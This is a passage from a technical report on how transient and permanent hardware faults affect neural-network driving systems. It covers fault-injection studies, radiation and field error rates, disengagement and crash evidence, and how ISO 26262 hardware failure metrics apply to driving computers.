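The 2026 paper also tested the importance ranking alone as a baseline, and the result hardly differed from driving without faults. In the 2024 study, a fault in one of the top 50 weights had made openpilot leave its lane in 16.3% of runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a gradient-based ranking does not find the dangerous faults.

Differences in the tests could explain much of the gap. In the 2024 tests, the corrupted weight was in place from the first frame. Hazards from the top-ranked weights appeared only after 15 seconds and became more frequent towards 50 seconds. In the 2026 tests, the baseline faults began at a random time between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, so a slow drift had less time to become a hazard.

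The flipped bits may have differed too. Some of the pairs flipped in 2024 included the top exponent bit. The random trials in 2026 flipped only sign bits. If the ranked trials did the same, they could not have made an important weight enormous.

A fair comparison would run both methods on the same version of openpilot, with the same bits and starting times. Until someone does that, the low baseline is weak evidence against the ranking, especially because the withdrawal concerns the injection method.

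### From a dangerous fault to a probability

A confirmed hazard proves that a particular fault can cause a crash in a particular situation. To estimate how often this would happen on the road, an engineer would have to add up every combination of fault and situation:

accidents per hour = Σ *r*(*f*) × *q*(*s*) × *a*(*f*, *s*)

Here *r*(*f*) is how often fault *f* occurs per hour of driving, *q*(*s*) is the share of driving time spent in situation *s*, and *a*(*f*, *s*) is the probability that the fault causes an accident in that situation. A search looks for combinations in which *a* is close to 1, but it does not measure *r* or *q*.

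For example, suppose one fault occurs once in a trillion hours and always causes a crash, but only in a situation that makes up 0.1% of driving. It causes one accident per 10^15 hours. Another fault occurs once in a million hours and causes a crash only 1% of the time, but in any situation. It causes one accident per 100 million hours, ten million times as many. A search for the worst case would rank the less important fault first.

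In Learning by Cheating, for example, the top 50 weights make up about one in every 425,000, so a random fault almost never hits them and their 14% accident rate barely affects the average. The best estimate of the accident rate for a random double flip on that road is still 5.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 7.5%. Like the shares of critical bits, this rate applies only if the bits have already flipped and the computer keeps using the corrupted weight.

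*FaultGene*'s tests are also skewed towards harmful cases. When a fault in a draft test had no meaningful effect, the developers had the language model revise the test, for instance by making the fault stronger or starting it at a different time. They later trained the model on the revised tests. This makes the tests more useful for finding weaknesses but less representative of ordinary faults.

Tests can focus on the informative cases and still give an estimate of the failure probability if the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. *TreeFI* does this for bit flips in image classifiers. It groups the values in a layer so that flipping a given bit has a similar effect throughout each group. It runs more tests on groups that are common or hard to predict, then weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of all values in fault-free operation.

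Suppose 1% of the values are sensitive and fail in 50% of tests, while the other 99% fail in 0.1%. If each group gets half of the tests, about 25% of all tests fail. Weighting the groups by their real shares gives a failure rate of 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. The unweighted estimate is about 40 times too high.

On ResNet8, *TreeFI* needed 34,934 injections, compared with 9.4 million for an exhaustive campaign, and its average errors stayed within the target of one percentage point. On a transformer, *TreeFI* and an older sampling method gave somewhat different failure rates, but the rates agreed once the researchers also applied the correction to the older method's results.

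None of the three driving searches makes such a correction, but DriveFI's results could be a starting point. Jha and colleagues suggest injecting random hardware faults only in the critical frames the search found, which make up 0.94% of all frames in their scenarios. Weighting the accident rate in those frames by 0.94%, and the rate in a sample of the other frames by 99.06%, then adding the two, would give an average for these scenarios. An estimate for real roads would also require data on how often such situations occur in traffic.

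The mix of faults would also have to be realistic. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed tensor processing units, a type of chip built for neural networks, to beams of neutrons, protons and heavy ions. The faults affected rectangular blocks of values, whereas most injection studies assume single flipped bits. DriveFI changes one variable at a time, and the 2024 study changed one weight, so neither search would find a crash that occurs only when a block of values is wrong.

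## How often hardware faults occur, and what field records show

To estimate accidents per hour, engineers need to know how often each fault occurs. Faults are too rare to measure by watching a single chip, so engineers either expose a few chips to far more radiation than they would receive on the road or collect error logs from thousands of machines.

### From beam hours to road hours

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues ran neural networks on two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the K40 and the V100, inside neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The beams have neutron energies similar to those in the atmosphere but deliver about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level.

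One hour in the beam therefore equals about 970 million hours at sea level. A car driven for an hour a day would need 2.7 million years to spend that long on the road. The failure rate follows from the number of errors and the total dose:

FIT = (errors ÷ neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10^9

For example, 20 errors in two hours of beam would mean about 10 FIT. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and narrowing the uncertainty to ±20% takes about 100 errors.

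The conversion works only if particles strike one at a time, as they do on the road, so the team kept the error rate below one per 1,000 program runs. The result covers only neutrons. Alpha particles from the packaging, voltage dips and ageing all add to a chip's real failure rate, but a few days in a beam don't measure their effects.

Most published beam results are ratios. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues withhold the absolute rates as business-sensitive, and *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), which also tested the K40, gives only relative rates. Makers of automotive chips generally share absolute rates with customers under confidentiality agreements, so an outsider cannot look up the rate for a particular driving computer.

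### What error-correcting memory leaves behind

The K40 tests compared the same chip with and without ECC, which covers its registers, shared memory and caches. The beam was narrow enough to miss the main memory. ECC cut silent errors in plain matrix multiplication by about a factor of ten, but it was less effective at reducing the errors that matter in a neural network.

When ECC was turned on, the share of silent errors that changed the network's detections rose from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1, an early object detector, and from 5% to 25% in Faster R-CNN, another detector. The share rose because ECC mostly removed errors that the networks would have tolerated anyway, and did not catch faults in the arithmetic and control circuits.

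The paper describes the silent error rate with ECC as "21% less" for YOLOv1 and 13.6% less for Faster R-CNN, but it probably means that ECC reduced the rate to 21% and 13.6% of its original level. Read literally, the figures would imply that ECC made dangerous errors in YOLOv1 six times as common, which is hard to believe. On the likelier reading, for every 100 silent errors without ECC, the number of dangerous errors rose from 8 to 13 in YOLOv1 and fell from 5 to 3 in Faster R-CNN, so ECC would have had little consistent effect on them.

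Crashes and other detected errors were more common than silent errors in every configuration. ECC raised the rate of detected errors by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits in one word.

### Rows and blocks of wrong values

Matrix multiplication accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested. When a neutron corrupted a multiplication, more than one number in the result was usually wrong. The wrong numbers formed part of a row or column, filled a rectangle, or were scattered.

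These shapes result from how the hardware is organized. An NVIDIA GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, which share scheduling circuits. One fault in a shared circuit can corrupt the results of all 32, and a thread sent to the wrong place can corrupt a whole tile of the matrix. ECC corrects many of the faults that cause single errors and rows, because those faults often start in memory. Rectangles usually start elsewhere, so they make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

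The team injected faults in software into YOLOv3, a later detector. In 32-bit floating point, flipping one bit in an instruction's result changed the detections in 2.9% of tests, while replacing the results of a whole group of threads with random values changed them in 50.1%. An equal mix of four fault types, including these two, produced 8.66 times as many dangerous errors as single flips alone in 32-bit floating point, and 3.53 times as many in 16-bit. The share of dangerous errors from the mix was close to the share seen in the beam.

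That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose an equal mix of the four types without any measurements of how often each occurs in the real chip. The team also injected faults only into images on which the beam had already caused dangerous errors. But the direction of the result is convincing, because a single bit flip cannot produce the rectangles that the beam did.

Chen and colleagues defend using single flips in their steering experiments by citing research in which flipping several bits affected a program much as flipping one did. That research doesn't settle whether the same is true of a fault that corrupts many separate values. In the later tests on Dave, about a fifth of random single flips were critical. If a fault flipped one random bit in each of 32 values, and the flips acted independently, at least one would be critical more than 99% of the time. This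 is only an illustration, because real errors in neighbouring values are not independent. Still, the single-flip figures for steering networks are probably too low for faults in shared circuits. Nobody seems to have published a beam test of a steering network.

### Altitude, chip size and smaller transistors

Air absorbs neutrons, so chips are exposed to more of them at higher altitudes. Denver, at 1,600 metres, gets about four times as many as a city at sea level, and an airliner at cruising altitude gets several hundred times as many. A driving computer with a neutron-induced failure rate of 10 FIT in New York would have a rate of about 40 FIT in Denver.

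The rate also grows with the amount of memory and logic on the chip. Tesla's 2019 driving chip has two neural-network accelerators with 32 megabytes of fast memory each, or 512 megabits total. At an assumed 50 FIT per megabit, that memory would have one upset every 39,000 hours of operation on average. A million such chips, each running for an hour a day, would have more than 9,000 upsets a year before any error correction.

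Papers often state that soft errors become more frequent as transistors shrink. Iurada and colleagues mention "increasing risks as transistors shrink", and Wan and colleagues expect smaller features to make the problem worse. Neither paper measures this trend. Chen and colleagues instead blame the growing size of computer systems, which is a safer claim.

A smaller memory cell needs less stray charge to flip, but it is also a smaller target and collects less of the charge that a particle leaves behind. Around 2012, chipmakers began to replace flat transistors with fin-shaped ones, which have little contact with the silicon underneath and collect even less charge. When Intel made this change at its 22-nanometre generation, it measured fewer upsets per bit in radiation tests than in the previous generation. A whole chip can still have more upsets than its predecessor if it holds many more bits.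 Running a chip at a lower voltage to save power also makes its cells easier to flip.

The K40's transistors belong to the 28-nanometre generation and the V100's to the 12-nanometre generation. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues scaled each chip's results to a different baseline, so the published figures cannot show which chip fails more often.

### Memory logs and computer fleets

Field logs include errors from every cause but seldom identify the cause. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reports 25,000 to 70,000 correctable errors per megabit per billion hours in the main memory (DRAM) of Google's servers, far more than laboratory tests had suggested. Only about 8% of modules had any of these errors in a year. The researchers concluded that most of the errors came from permanent faults rather than particle strikes, since a single damaged cell can produce thousands.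 ECC repaired nearly all errors, but about 0.22% of modules a year had one that it could not repair.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training a large AI model on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It attributes 72 of them to the GPUs' main memory and 6 to silent data corruption.

| Machines | Event counted | Work already done by ECC | Events per billion device-hours |
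|---|---|---|---|
| Google servers, 2009 | Memory module with an uncorrectable error | Repaired the correctable errors | about 250 |
| Meta's H100 GPUs, 2024 | Interruption caused by GPU memory | Repaired the correctable errors | about 3,400 |
| Meta's H100 GPUs, 2024 | Interruption traced to silent corruption | Repaired or detected most memory errors | about 280 |

None of these rates applies directly to a car. They mix transient with permanent faults, and the H100 is a much larger chip than most driving computers use, with far more memory. A computer in a car is also exposed to more vibration and wider temperature swings than a server. The figure of 280 includes only silent errors that somebody eventually noticed, so the true rate was probably higher.

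A newer GPU can be less reliable than its predecessor in some parts and more reliable in others. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours at an American supercomputing centre, found that memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often on the H100 as on the older A100. The H100's other critical hardware was more reliable, despite its smaller transistors.

Large companies have also found processors that repeatedly calculate wrong answers without reporting an error. In *Cores that Don't Count* (2021), Google engineers estimated that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines behave this way. Meta described a processor in which one core returned 0 every time it calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, which is 156. These faults come from manufacturing defects or wear, so they provide little evidence about faults caused by cosmic rays. They still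 matter for cars because permanent faults did more harm than transient ones in the 2022 driving simulations.

### Disengagement reports from California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning that the human driver takes over because of a failure or a safety concern. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles, most of them driven by Waymo. A program assigned each disengagement a cause by searching for key phrases in the company's written description.

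The team attributed 64% of the disengagements to machine learning, mainly failures to recognise something on the road. It put another 33.6% in a "system" category, which combines hardware and software and includes sensor problems, overloaded processors, crashed programs and networks that could not keep up with the data. One typical entry, from Nissan, reads "Software module froze". The team had no category for transient faults.

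Chen and colleagues summarise a study of self-driving failures, evidently the one by Banerjee and colleagues, and then write that "many of these failures are due to hardware transient faults". The study's data don't support that claim. A flipped bit could freeze a program, but so could an ordinary bug, and the reports don't show which one did.

The distance driven also makes the claim very unlikely. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, the cars drove for about 45,000 hours. To explain even a tenth of the disengagements, transient faults would have had to occur once every 84 hours, a rate of about 12 million FIT, or 3,500 times the highest rate in the table above. At the rate in the table, all the cars together would have had about a 15% chance of even one such fault. Prototypes with several computers and less protection might have considerably higher fault rates, but hardly thousands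 of times higher.

Later data have the same limits. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis that attributed 26% of disengagements to "hardware and software discrepancy", and notes that California sets no standard categories of cause. The share of disengagements in Banerjee and colleagues' "system" category ranged from 12% at Delphi to 83% at Volkswagen. This range may reflect how the companies write their reports as much as how their cars fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites differences in reporting practice as a reason not to compare manufacturers.

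The reports cannot prove that silent hardware errors are harmless either. If a wrong value nudged the car sideways and the driver took over, the company would probably record the cause as a planning or control error. If the car corrected itself, there would be no report.

### The Toyota dispute

Schmedding and colleagues write that transient faults "have already contributed to vehicle crashes". The only source they cite for this is a 2013 article in the trade magazine EE Times, *Toyota Case: Single Bit Flip That Killed*, about a dispute over Toyotas that reportedly accelerated on their own. These cars had electronic throttles but no self-driving computers.

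In February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that its road-safety agency, NHTSA, working with NASA engineers, had found no electronic cause for the dangerous incidents. The known causes were mechanical. Accelerator pedals had stuck or become trapped, for example under a floor mat. Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States for these two defects, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed on Toyota*.

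NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* lists a "single event upset", a bit flipped by a particle, among the possible throttle faults. NASA found no evidence of an electronic cause, which is a weaker conclusion than Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood's announcement that there was no such cause. A report for Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, objected that NASA had concentrated on one scenario, in which the throttle opened wide, the brakes seemed not to work and the computer stored no fault code.

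The bit-flip account became prominent in October 2013, at a trial in Oklahoma over a 2007 crash. A 2005 Camry had failed to stop at the end of a motorway exit, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing the passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs who had examined Toyota's source code, testified that one flipped bit in the table of running tasks could shut down the task that calculated the throttle angle. The throttle could then stay open, and several of the safety checks would fail too because they ran in the same task. His team had shown the effect by deliberately flipping such bits in test cars. He also testified that the memory holding the table had no error correction.

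The jury found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million in compensation and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Nobody recovered a corrupted value from the car, but civil plaintiffs have to show only that their account is more likely true than not, so the jury did not have to identify which bit flipped or explain how.

Even if a bit did flip, a software defect may have caused it rather than a particle. Barr described defects, such as a program overrunning its allotted memory, that could corrupt the same table. The trial therefore supports the claim that a flipped bit *could* have held the throttle open in this design. It does not establish that a transient hardware fault caused the crash, so "have already contributed" is too strong.

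### Recalls and the Airbus A320

Recalls of car computers have mostly concerned permanent faults. In 2021, Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars because the flash memory in their display computers wore out after too many writes. In January 2025, it recalled about 239,000 because a short circuit could damage the board of the car's main computer. Both faults could cause the driver to lose the reversing camera image, and neither recall was about wrong steering commands.

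No car recall seems to name a transient fault in a driving computer as the defect. This is only weak evidence that such faults are rare, because recalls are poorly suited to finding them. A bad batch of boards produces a cluster of identical failures, but the particles that flip bits strike good and bad chips alike, so a regulator would have to notice that the design itself tolerates flipped bits badly.

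A similar incident occurred in aviation on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched down for four or five seconds. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the notice Airbus sent to airlines a month later, which describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one flight-control computer when it ran software version L104. European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that most aircraft had to return to the previous software, but about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware.

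The cause of the incident is less certain. Visual Approach's industry newsletter *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* disputes that there was a flare at the time. The fault would not have required one, since cosmic rays strike aircraft constantly. Daniels (2026) suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the new software added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. The American investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026.

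### Why a crash leaves so little evidence

A transient fault does not damage the chip, and the wrong value it leaves may last only milliseconds before the program overwrites it. Any copy still in working memory is lost when a crash cuts the power.

A car's event data recorder is unlikely to identify a hardware fault, because it typically stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings. These can show that the throttle opened, but not which number inside the computer was wrong. Memory with ECC can log the errors it corrects or detects, but not silent errors.

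Investigators have to rely on indirect arguments. They can rule out other causes, or show, as Barr did, that a flipped bit would produce the same behaviour. Neither method is strong, because software bugs can also be rare and hard to reproduce.

A driving computer could count the errors in its critical values and record the time of each. The landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept a similar count. It stored three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the software restored it from the other two and added one to a count in memory that survives a loss of power. With such records, an investigator could check whether an error occurred just before a crash, and the manufacturer could add up the counts across its cars to measure the error rate on real roads.

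## What automotive safety standards require

Beam tests and error logs give an idea of how often hardware faults occur. To determine how often a car can tolerate them, carmakers mostly use ISO 26262, an international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk due to malfunctioning electronics. The standard covers both design mistakes and random hardware failures. It was first published in 2011, and the current second edition dates from December 2018.

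ISO 26262 requires engineers to first assess how dangerous a malfunction would be, then meet stricter hardware requirements for greater danger. It therefore has no single failure rate limit for all car electronics.

### From a hazard to a hardware requirement

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets the order of the first steps. Engineers define the "item", the system or group of systems that performs a function in the car, such as lane keeping. They then look for malfunctions that could hurt somebody, grade the danger of each, and write safety goals to prevent them. They derive requirements for sensors, computers, software and motors from these goals.

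Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied these steps to a generic lane-keeping system in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, written for the American road-safety agency NHTSA. They considered what would happen if each of 24 functions did too much, too little, nothing, or the opposite of what it should. They identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could endanger the car. In one of them, the computer calculates the right amount of steering but in the wrong direction, which a flipped sign bit might cause.

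The 113 malfunctions lead to only five hazards, and each hazard has one safety goal. The table traces one hazard and its safety goal down to the hardware. The first two rows come from the study, and the other three are illustrative.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane |
| Safety goal | Prevent this (ASIL D, the strictest grade) |
| Functional requirement | Detect a wrong steering command and replace it before the car leaves its lane |
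| Technical requirement | Check every command against a second calculation, and switch to a fallback within 0.2 seconds if they disagree |
| Hardware requirement | The checking circuit tests itself every time the car starts |

A safety goal describes the behaviour of the car, so it applies equally to a steering network and to a modular stack.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) is a grade from A to D that engineers derive from three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where a given malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly prevent the harm.

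The standard uses a lookup table to assign the ASIL, but adding the three ratings gives the same answer when each is at least 1. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a system steers a car into oncoming traffic at 40 to 100 km/h on an undivided main road. Becker and colleagues rate the severity of a head-on collision S3. They rate exposure E4, because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions. If the driver is not watching the road, controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, so the goal of preventing this steering error gets ASIL D.

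Exposure refers to the driving situation, not the fault. A bit flip that happens once in a million years doesn't lower the grade, because engineers only account for its rarity later, when they compare the hardware's failure rate with a target.

The grade also depends on who could take over. At Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation, the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. Level 4 cars need no driver under certain conditions, and Level 5 cars never need one.

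| Malfunction | Levels 1 and 2, attentive driver | Level 2, inattentive driver | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too much | D | D | D |
| Steers too little | B | D | D |
| Stops working unexpectedly | B | D | D |

Excessive steering is rated ASIL D even with an attentive driver, because the driver may not be able to react in time. An attentive driver makes more difference when the system responds to a fault by switching itself off. The system can safely do this if such a driver is holding the wheel, but otherwise switching off is as dangerous as steering wrongly.

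Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to turn their attention back to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 278 metres in 10 seconds. The team found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability in highly automated cars, so it assumed C3 for Levels 4 and 5.

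Steer-by-wire cars, which have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, face a similar problem even with a driver. ISO 19725 (ISO, 2026) assigns ASIL D both to steering that the driver did not command and to a loss of response to the steering wheel. After a fault, the steering must keep working until the car has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver. The standard covers only manual driving, so it has no requirements for a neural network that calculates the steering angle.

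### The fault-tolerant time interval

A protection can detect every fault and still be useless if it acts too late. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and the dangerous event it could cause if no protection acted. The protection therefore has to satisfy

detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

In the earlier motorway example, the car had to start correcting a false steering command within 0.32 seconds to stay in its lane. A checker that takes three camera frames (0.1 seconds) to detect the error and 0.15 seconds to switch to a fallback would be fast enough, but a two-second software restart would be too slow.

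The interval is longer at low speed. At 20 km/h, a 60-degree error at the steering wheel produces a sideways acceleration of only about 0.8 m/s², and the car takes 1.4 seconds instead of 0.45 to leave its lane.

Under the hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018), engineers cannot count a protection in the hardware metrics if it controls a fault only after the deadline. If the car cannot reach a safe state in time, a fallback may keep it driving for a limited period, which the standard calls emergency operation. For a car without a driver, this usually means steering to a safe place to stop.

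### Three measures of hardware failure

To calculate the metrics, engineers start with the failure rate λ of each safety-related part, in FIT, and sort the part's faults by their effect. Single-point and residual faults each violate the safety goal on their own. A single-point fault occurs in a part with no protection, while a residual fault occurs in a part whose protection misses it. A latent fault, such as a broken checker that approves every command, goes unnoticed and becomes dangerous only when something else fails too.

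The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal directly:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) / Σλ

The latent-fault metric (LFM) does the same for latent faults, after leaving out the faults that violate the goal directly:

LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

The sums cover all safety-related hardware in the item. Both metrics are percentages, so they measure how good the protection is but not how many failures remain.

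That is the purpose of the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), which In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* describes as an estimated rate of hazards from such failures. The second edition treats it as an average probability of failure per hour over the item's operating life, a change that *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains. For a simple design with one computer and one checker, it is approximately

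PMHF ≈ Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) + ½ × λ_computer × λ_checker × *T*

The last term covers the case in which the checker fails unnoticed and the computer fails later. *T* is the number of hours the broken checker can go undetected. The factor of ½ is there because the checker has to fail first.

Infineon, a chipmaker, lists the following target values from the 2018 edition. Its competitor Texas Instruments (2020) gives the last row in FIT.

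| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

Suppose the safety-related hardware for a steering function has a total fault rate of 2,000 FIT, including 15 FIT from faults that the protections miss and 100 FIT from latent faults in the checker. The SPFM of 99.25% and the LFM of about 95% meet the ASIL D targets, but the PMHF is at least 15 FIT, which is above its target. If a broken checker can go unnoticed for 10,000 hours, the last term adds about 1 FIT. Testing the checker at every start makes that term negligible. For ASIL C and D, ISO suggests checking for latent faults at least once per drive, unless the design specifies another interval.

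A small chip can meet the PMHF target but miss the SPFM target. Texas Instruments (2021) reports a raw failure rate of 19.31 FIT for the TCAN1167-Q1, which connects a car's computers to its data network. Transient faults account for 1.20 of those FIT. The chip's PMHF is only 3.67 FIT, well below the ASIL D limit of 10, but its SPFM is 80.75%, which misses even the ASIL B target. A carmaker could still use it in an ASIL D system by adding checks elsewhere, since the targets apply to the item as a whole.

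### What the 10 FIT figure covers

The 10 FIT figure in ISO 26262 is not a limit for a driving chip, although research papers on faults in neural networks often describe it as one.

The 10 FIT target applies to the whole item, which for automated steering can include the cameras, the computer, the power supply and the electronics of the steering motor. The chip is allotted only part of this, perhaps 3 FIT. The target counts only failures that violate a particular safety goal and that the protections did not stop in time. A chip with 1,000 FIT of raw faults can therefore meet its share if enough of them are harmless or detected.

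The tables in the standard present these values as a "possible source" for a target, not as fixed legal limits. A manufacturer can instead derive a target from field data or calculations for a similar design that has proved reliable. The standard recommends the targets for ASIL B and requires them for ASIL C and D, though a manufacturer can depart from a requirement if it documents an acceptable reason.

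The second edition also allows for items made up of several systems. Each system can have its own target of 10 FIT, as long as the total for the item grows by no more than a factor of ten. ISO 19725 accordingly lets a manufacturer divide steer-by-wire into as many as ten systems, which could raise the limit for the whole steering function to 100 FIT.

Two computers that share an ASIL D steering goal must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures together, even if each is developed to ASIL B. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts and develop each to a lower grade, such as ASIL B. But according to the standard's vocabulary (ISO, 2018), this does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures.

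Instead of calculating the PMHF, manufacturers can use a second method that the standard accepts, the evaluation of each cause of safety goal violation (EEC), which examines hardware parts one at a time rather than adding up their failure rates. For ASIL D, an unprotected part whose failure would violate the goal must have a rate below 0.1 FIT. It also needs a dedicated measure, such as running every unit under stress before sale to remove weak ones. If protection covers at least 99% of the part's dangerous faults, its rate can be up to 10 FIT. The EEC probably suits circuit boards made of many simple components better than a large driving chip, which engineers would have to divide into smaller blocks.

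### A budget for a driving computer

Suppose 1,000 FIT of raw faults reach the computation despite error-correcting memory. The rate of dangerous failures then depends almost entirely on what share of those faults becomes dangerous.

| Share that becomes dangerous | Where the share comes from | Rate left | Further faults the protections must stop to reach 10 FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Accidents and path deviations after transient GPU faults in the 2022 simulations | 4 FIT | None |
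| 40% | Roughly the share of critical bits in Dave at 60 degrees and in Comma.ai at 5 degrees | 400 FIT | 97.5% |

This is only an illustration, because the two shares come from different injection methods. The 2022 simulations corrupted instruction results, while Chen and colleagues corrupted finished activations. Neither method starts from the physical fault, so both shares may be too high for raw faults.

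The lower share, 0.4%, errs in the other direction. It leaves out faults that did no harm only because no traffic was in the way, as often happened in the simulation. ISO 26262 already accounts for the driving situation in the exposure rating, so leaving these faults out would count that situation twice. For example, a fault that pushes the car a metre across the lane marking violates the safety goal even if nobody is there. The confidence interval around the 0.4% corresponds to 1.5 to 8.7 FIT.

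Software crashes need a failure-rate budget too. In the same simulations, 8.3% of the faults made the software hang or crash, which would be 83 FIT here. Those faults would fall under an ASIL B goal with an attentive driver, but without one, preventing an unexpected loss of steering is a separate ASIL D goal with its own budget of 10 FIT. Even if the computer could use all 10 FIT, a fallback would have to take over successfully in at least 88% of the hangs and crashes.

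A target of 10 FIT sounds tiny, but there are many cars. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so

400,000,000 hours × 10 failures / 1,000,000,000 hours = 4 failures a year

At 400 FIT, there would be 160 failures in 400 million hours of operation. Each would violate the safety goal but not necessarily cause a crash. At 10 FIT, a car driven 6,000 hours over its life has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of such a failure. The target applies per hour, not per car, so cars that spend far more time on the road, such as robotaxis, can have more failures and still meet it. At 10 FIT, a million robotaxis driving 5,000 hours a year would have 50 such failures a year.

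### Where natural masking counts

Much of the budget depends on masking inside the network. ISO 26262 allows engineers to count it, but only in the right place. A masked fault can count as a "safe fault", one that does not noticeably raise the chance of violating the safety goal. Diagnostic coverage is a different quantity. It measures the share of faults that a protection detects or controls, and ISO's vocabulary normally leaves safe faults out of it. The two enter the calculation separately:

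λ_residual = λ × (1 − safe share) × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

Suppose a chip has 1,000 FIT, the network masks 80% of the faults, and a checker catches 180 of the remaining 200 FIT. The coverage is 90%, which leaves 20 FIT. If an engineer counted the masked faults as detected, the reported coverage would be 98%. Using that number in the formula along with the safe share of 80% would count the masked faults twice and give 4 FIT, a fifth of the correct value.

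Counting critical bits is not enough to decide which faults are safe. The threshold for a safe error has to follow from the safety goal, and therefore from the car's speed and the time it has to recover. The standard gives no special meaning to a threshold of 5 or 60 degrees. An error that lasts one frame may be safe even if an error of the same size would be dangerous when caused by a fault in a stored weight. Permanent and transient faults therefore need separate estimates, as in the figures from Texas Instruments.

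The estimate also applies only to one network in one number format, so a manufacturer that retrains its steering network would have to repeat the tests or show that the old estimate is still cautious enough. Assuming that no faults are masked is simpler, but then the protections have to catch 99% of faults to reduce the rate from 1,000 FIT to 10.

Chipmakers often don't know which network a customer will run, but they can develop a chip based on assumptions about its use. The company that builds the chip into a car then has to check those assumptions. Part 11 of ISO 26262, new in the 2018 edition, helps chipmakers apply the standard, for example when estimating failure rates and dealing with transient faults. It contains no requirements of its own, and ISO describes its content as "possible interpretations" of the other parts, accepting that others are possible.

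### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers how well a system performs when everything works as designed, which ISO 26262 does not cover. ISO 21448 applies to systems that depend on sensors and software for information about their surroundings, including driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5.

The missed bend described at the start of this report falls under ISO 26262 if a flipped bit, a software bug or a frozen camera caused it, and under ISO 21448 if the network predicted the wrong angle without any such fault. PilotNet's failure on the altered course in Las Vegas also falls under ISO 21448.

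A driving computer can therefore meet every hardware target and still steer badly. PilotNet averaged 500 km between human takeovers in 2020. At an assumed 100 km/h, that is one takeover every five hours, or 200 million per billion hours. Most takeovers are not hazards, so this rate is not comparable with 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours), but the gap is very large. In a system at that stage of development, random hardware faults would be a very small part of the risk.

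Neural networks fit awkwardly into ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because nobody programs their behaviour line by line. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is meant to address this (ISO, 2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to AI systems that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 to those whose abilities are insufficient. Its scope explicitly includes random hardware errors of AI elements.

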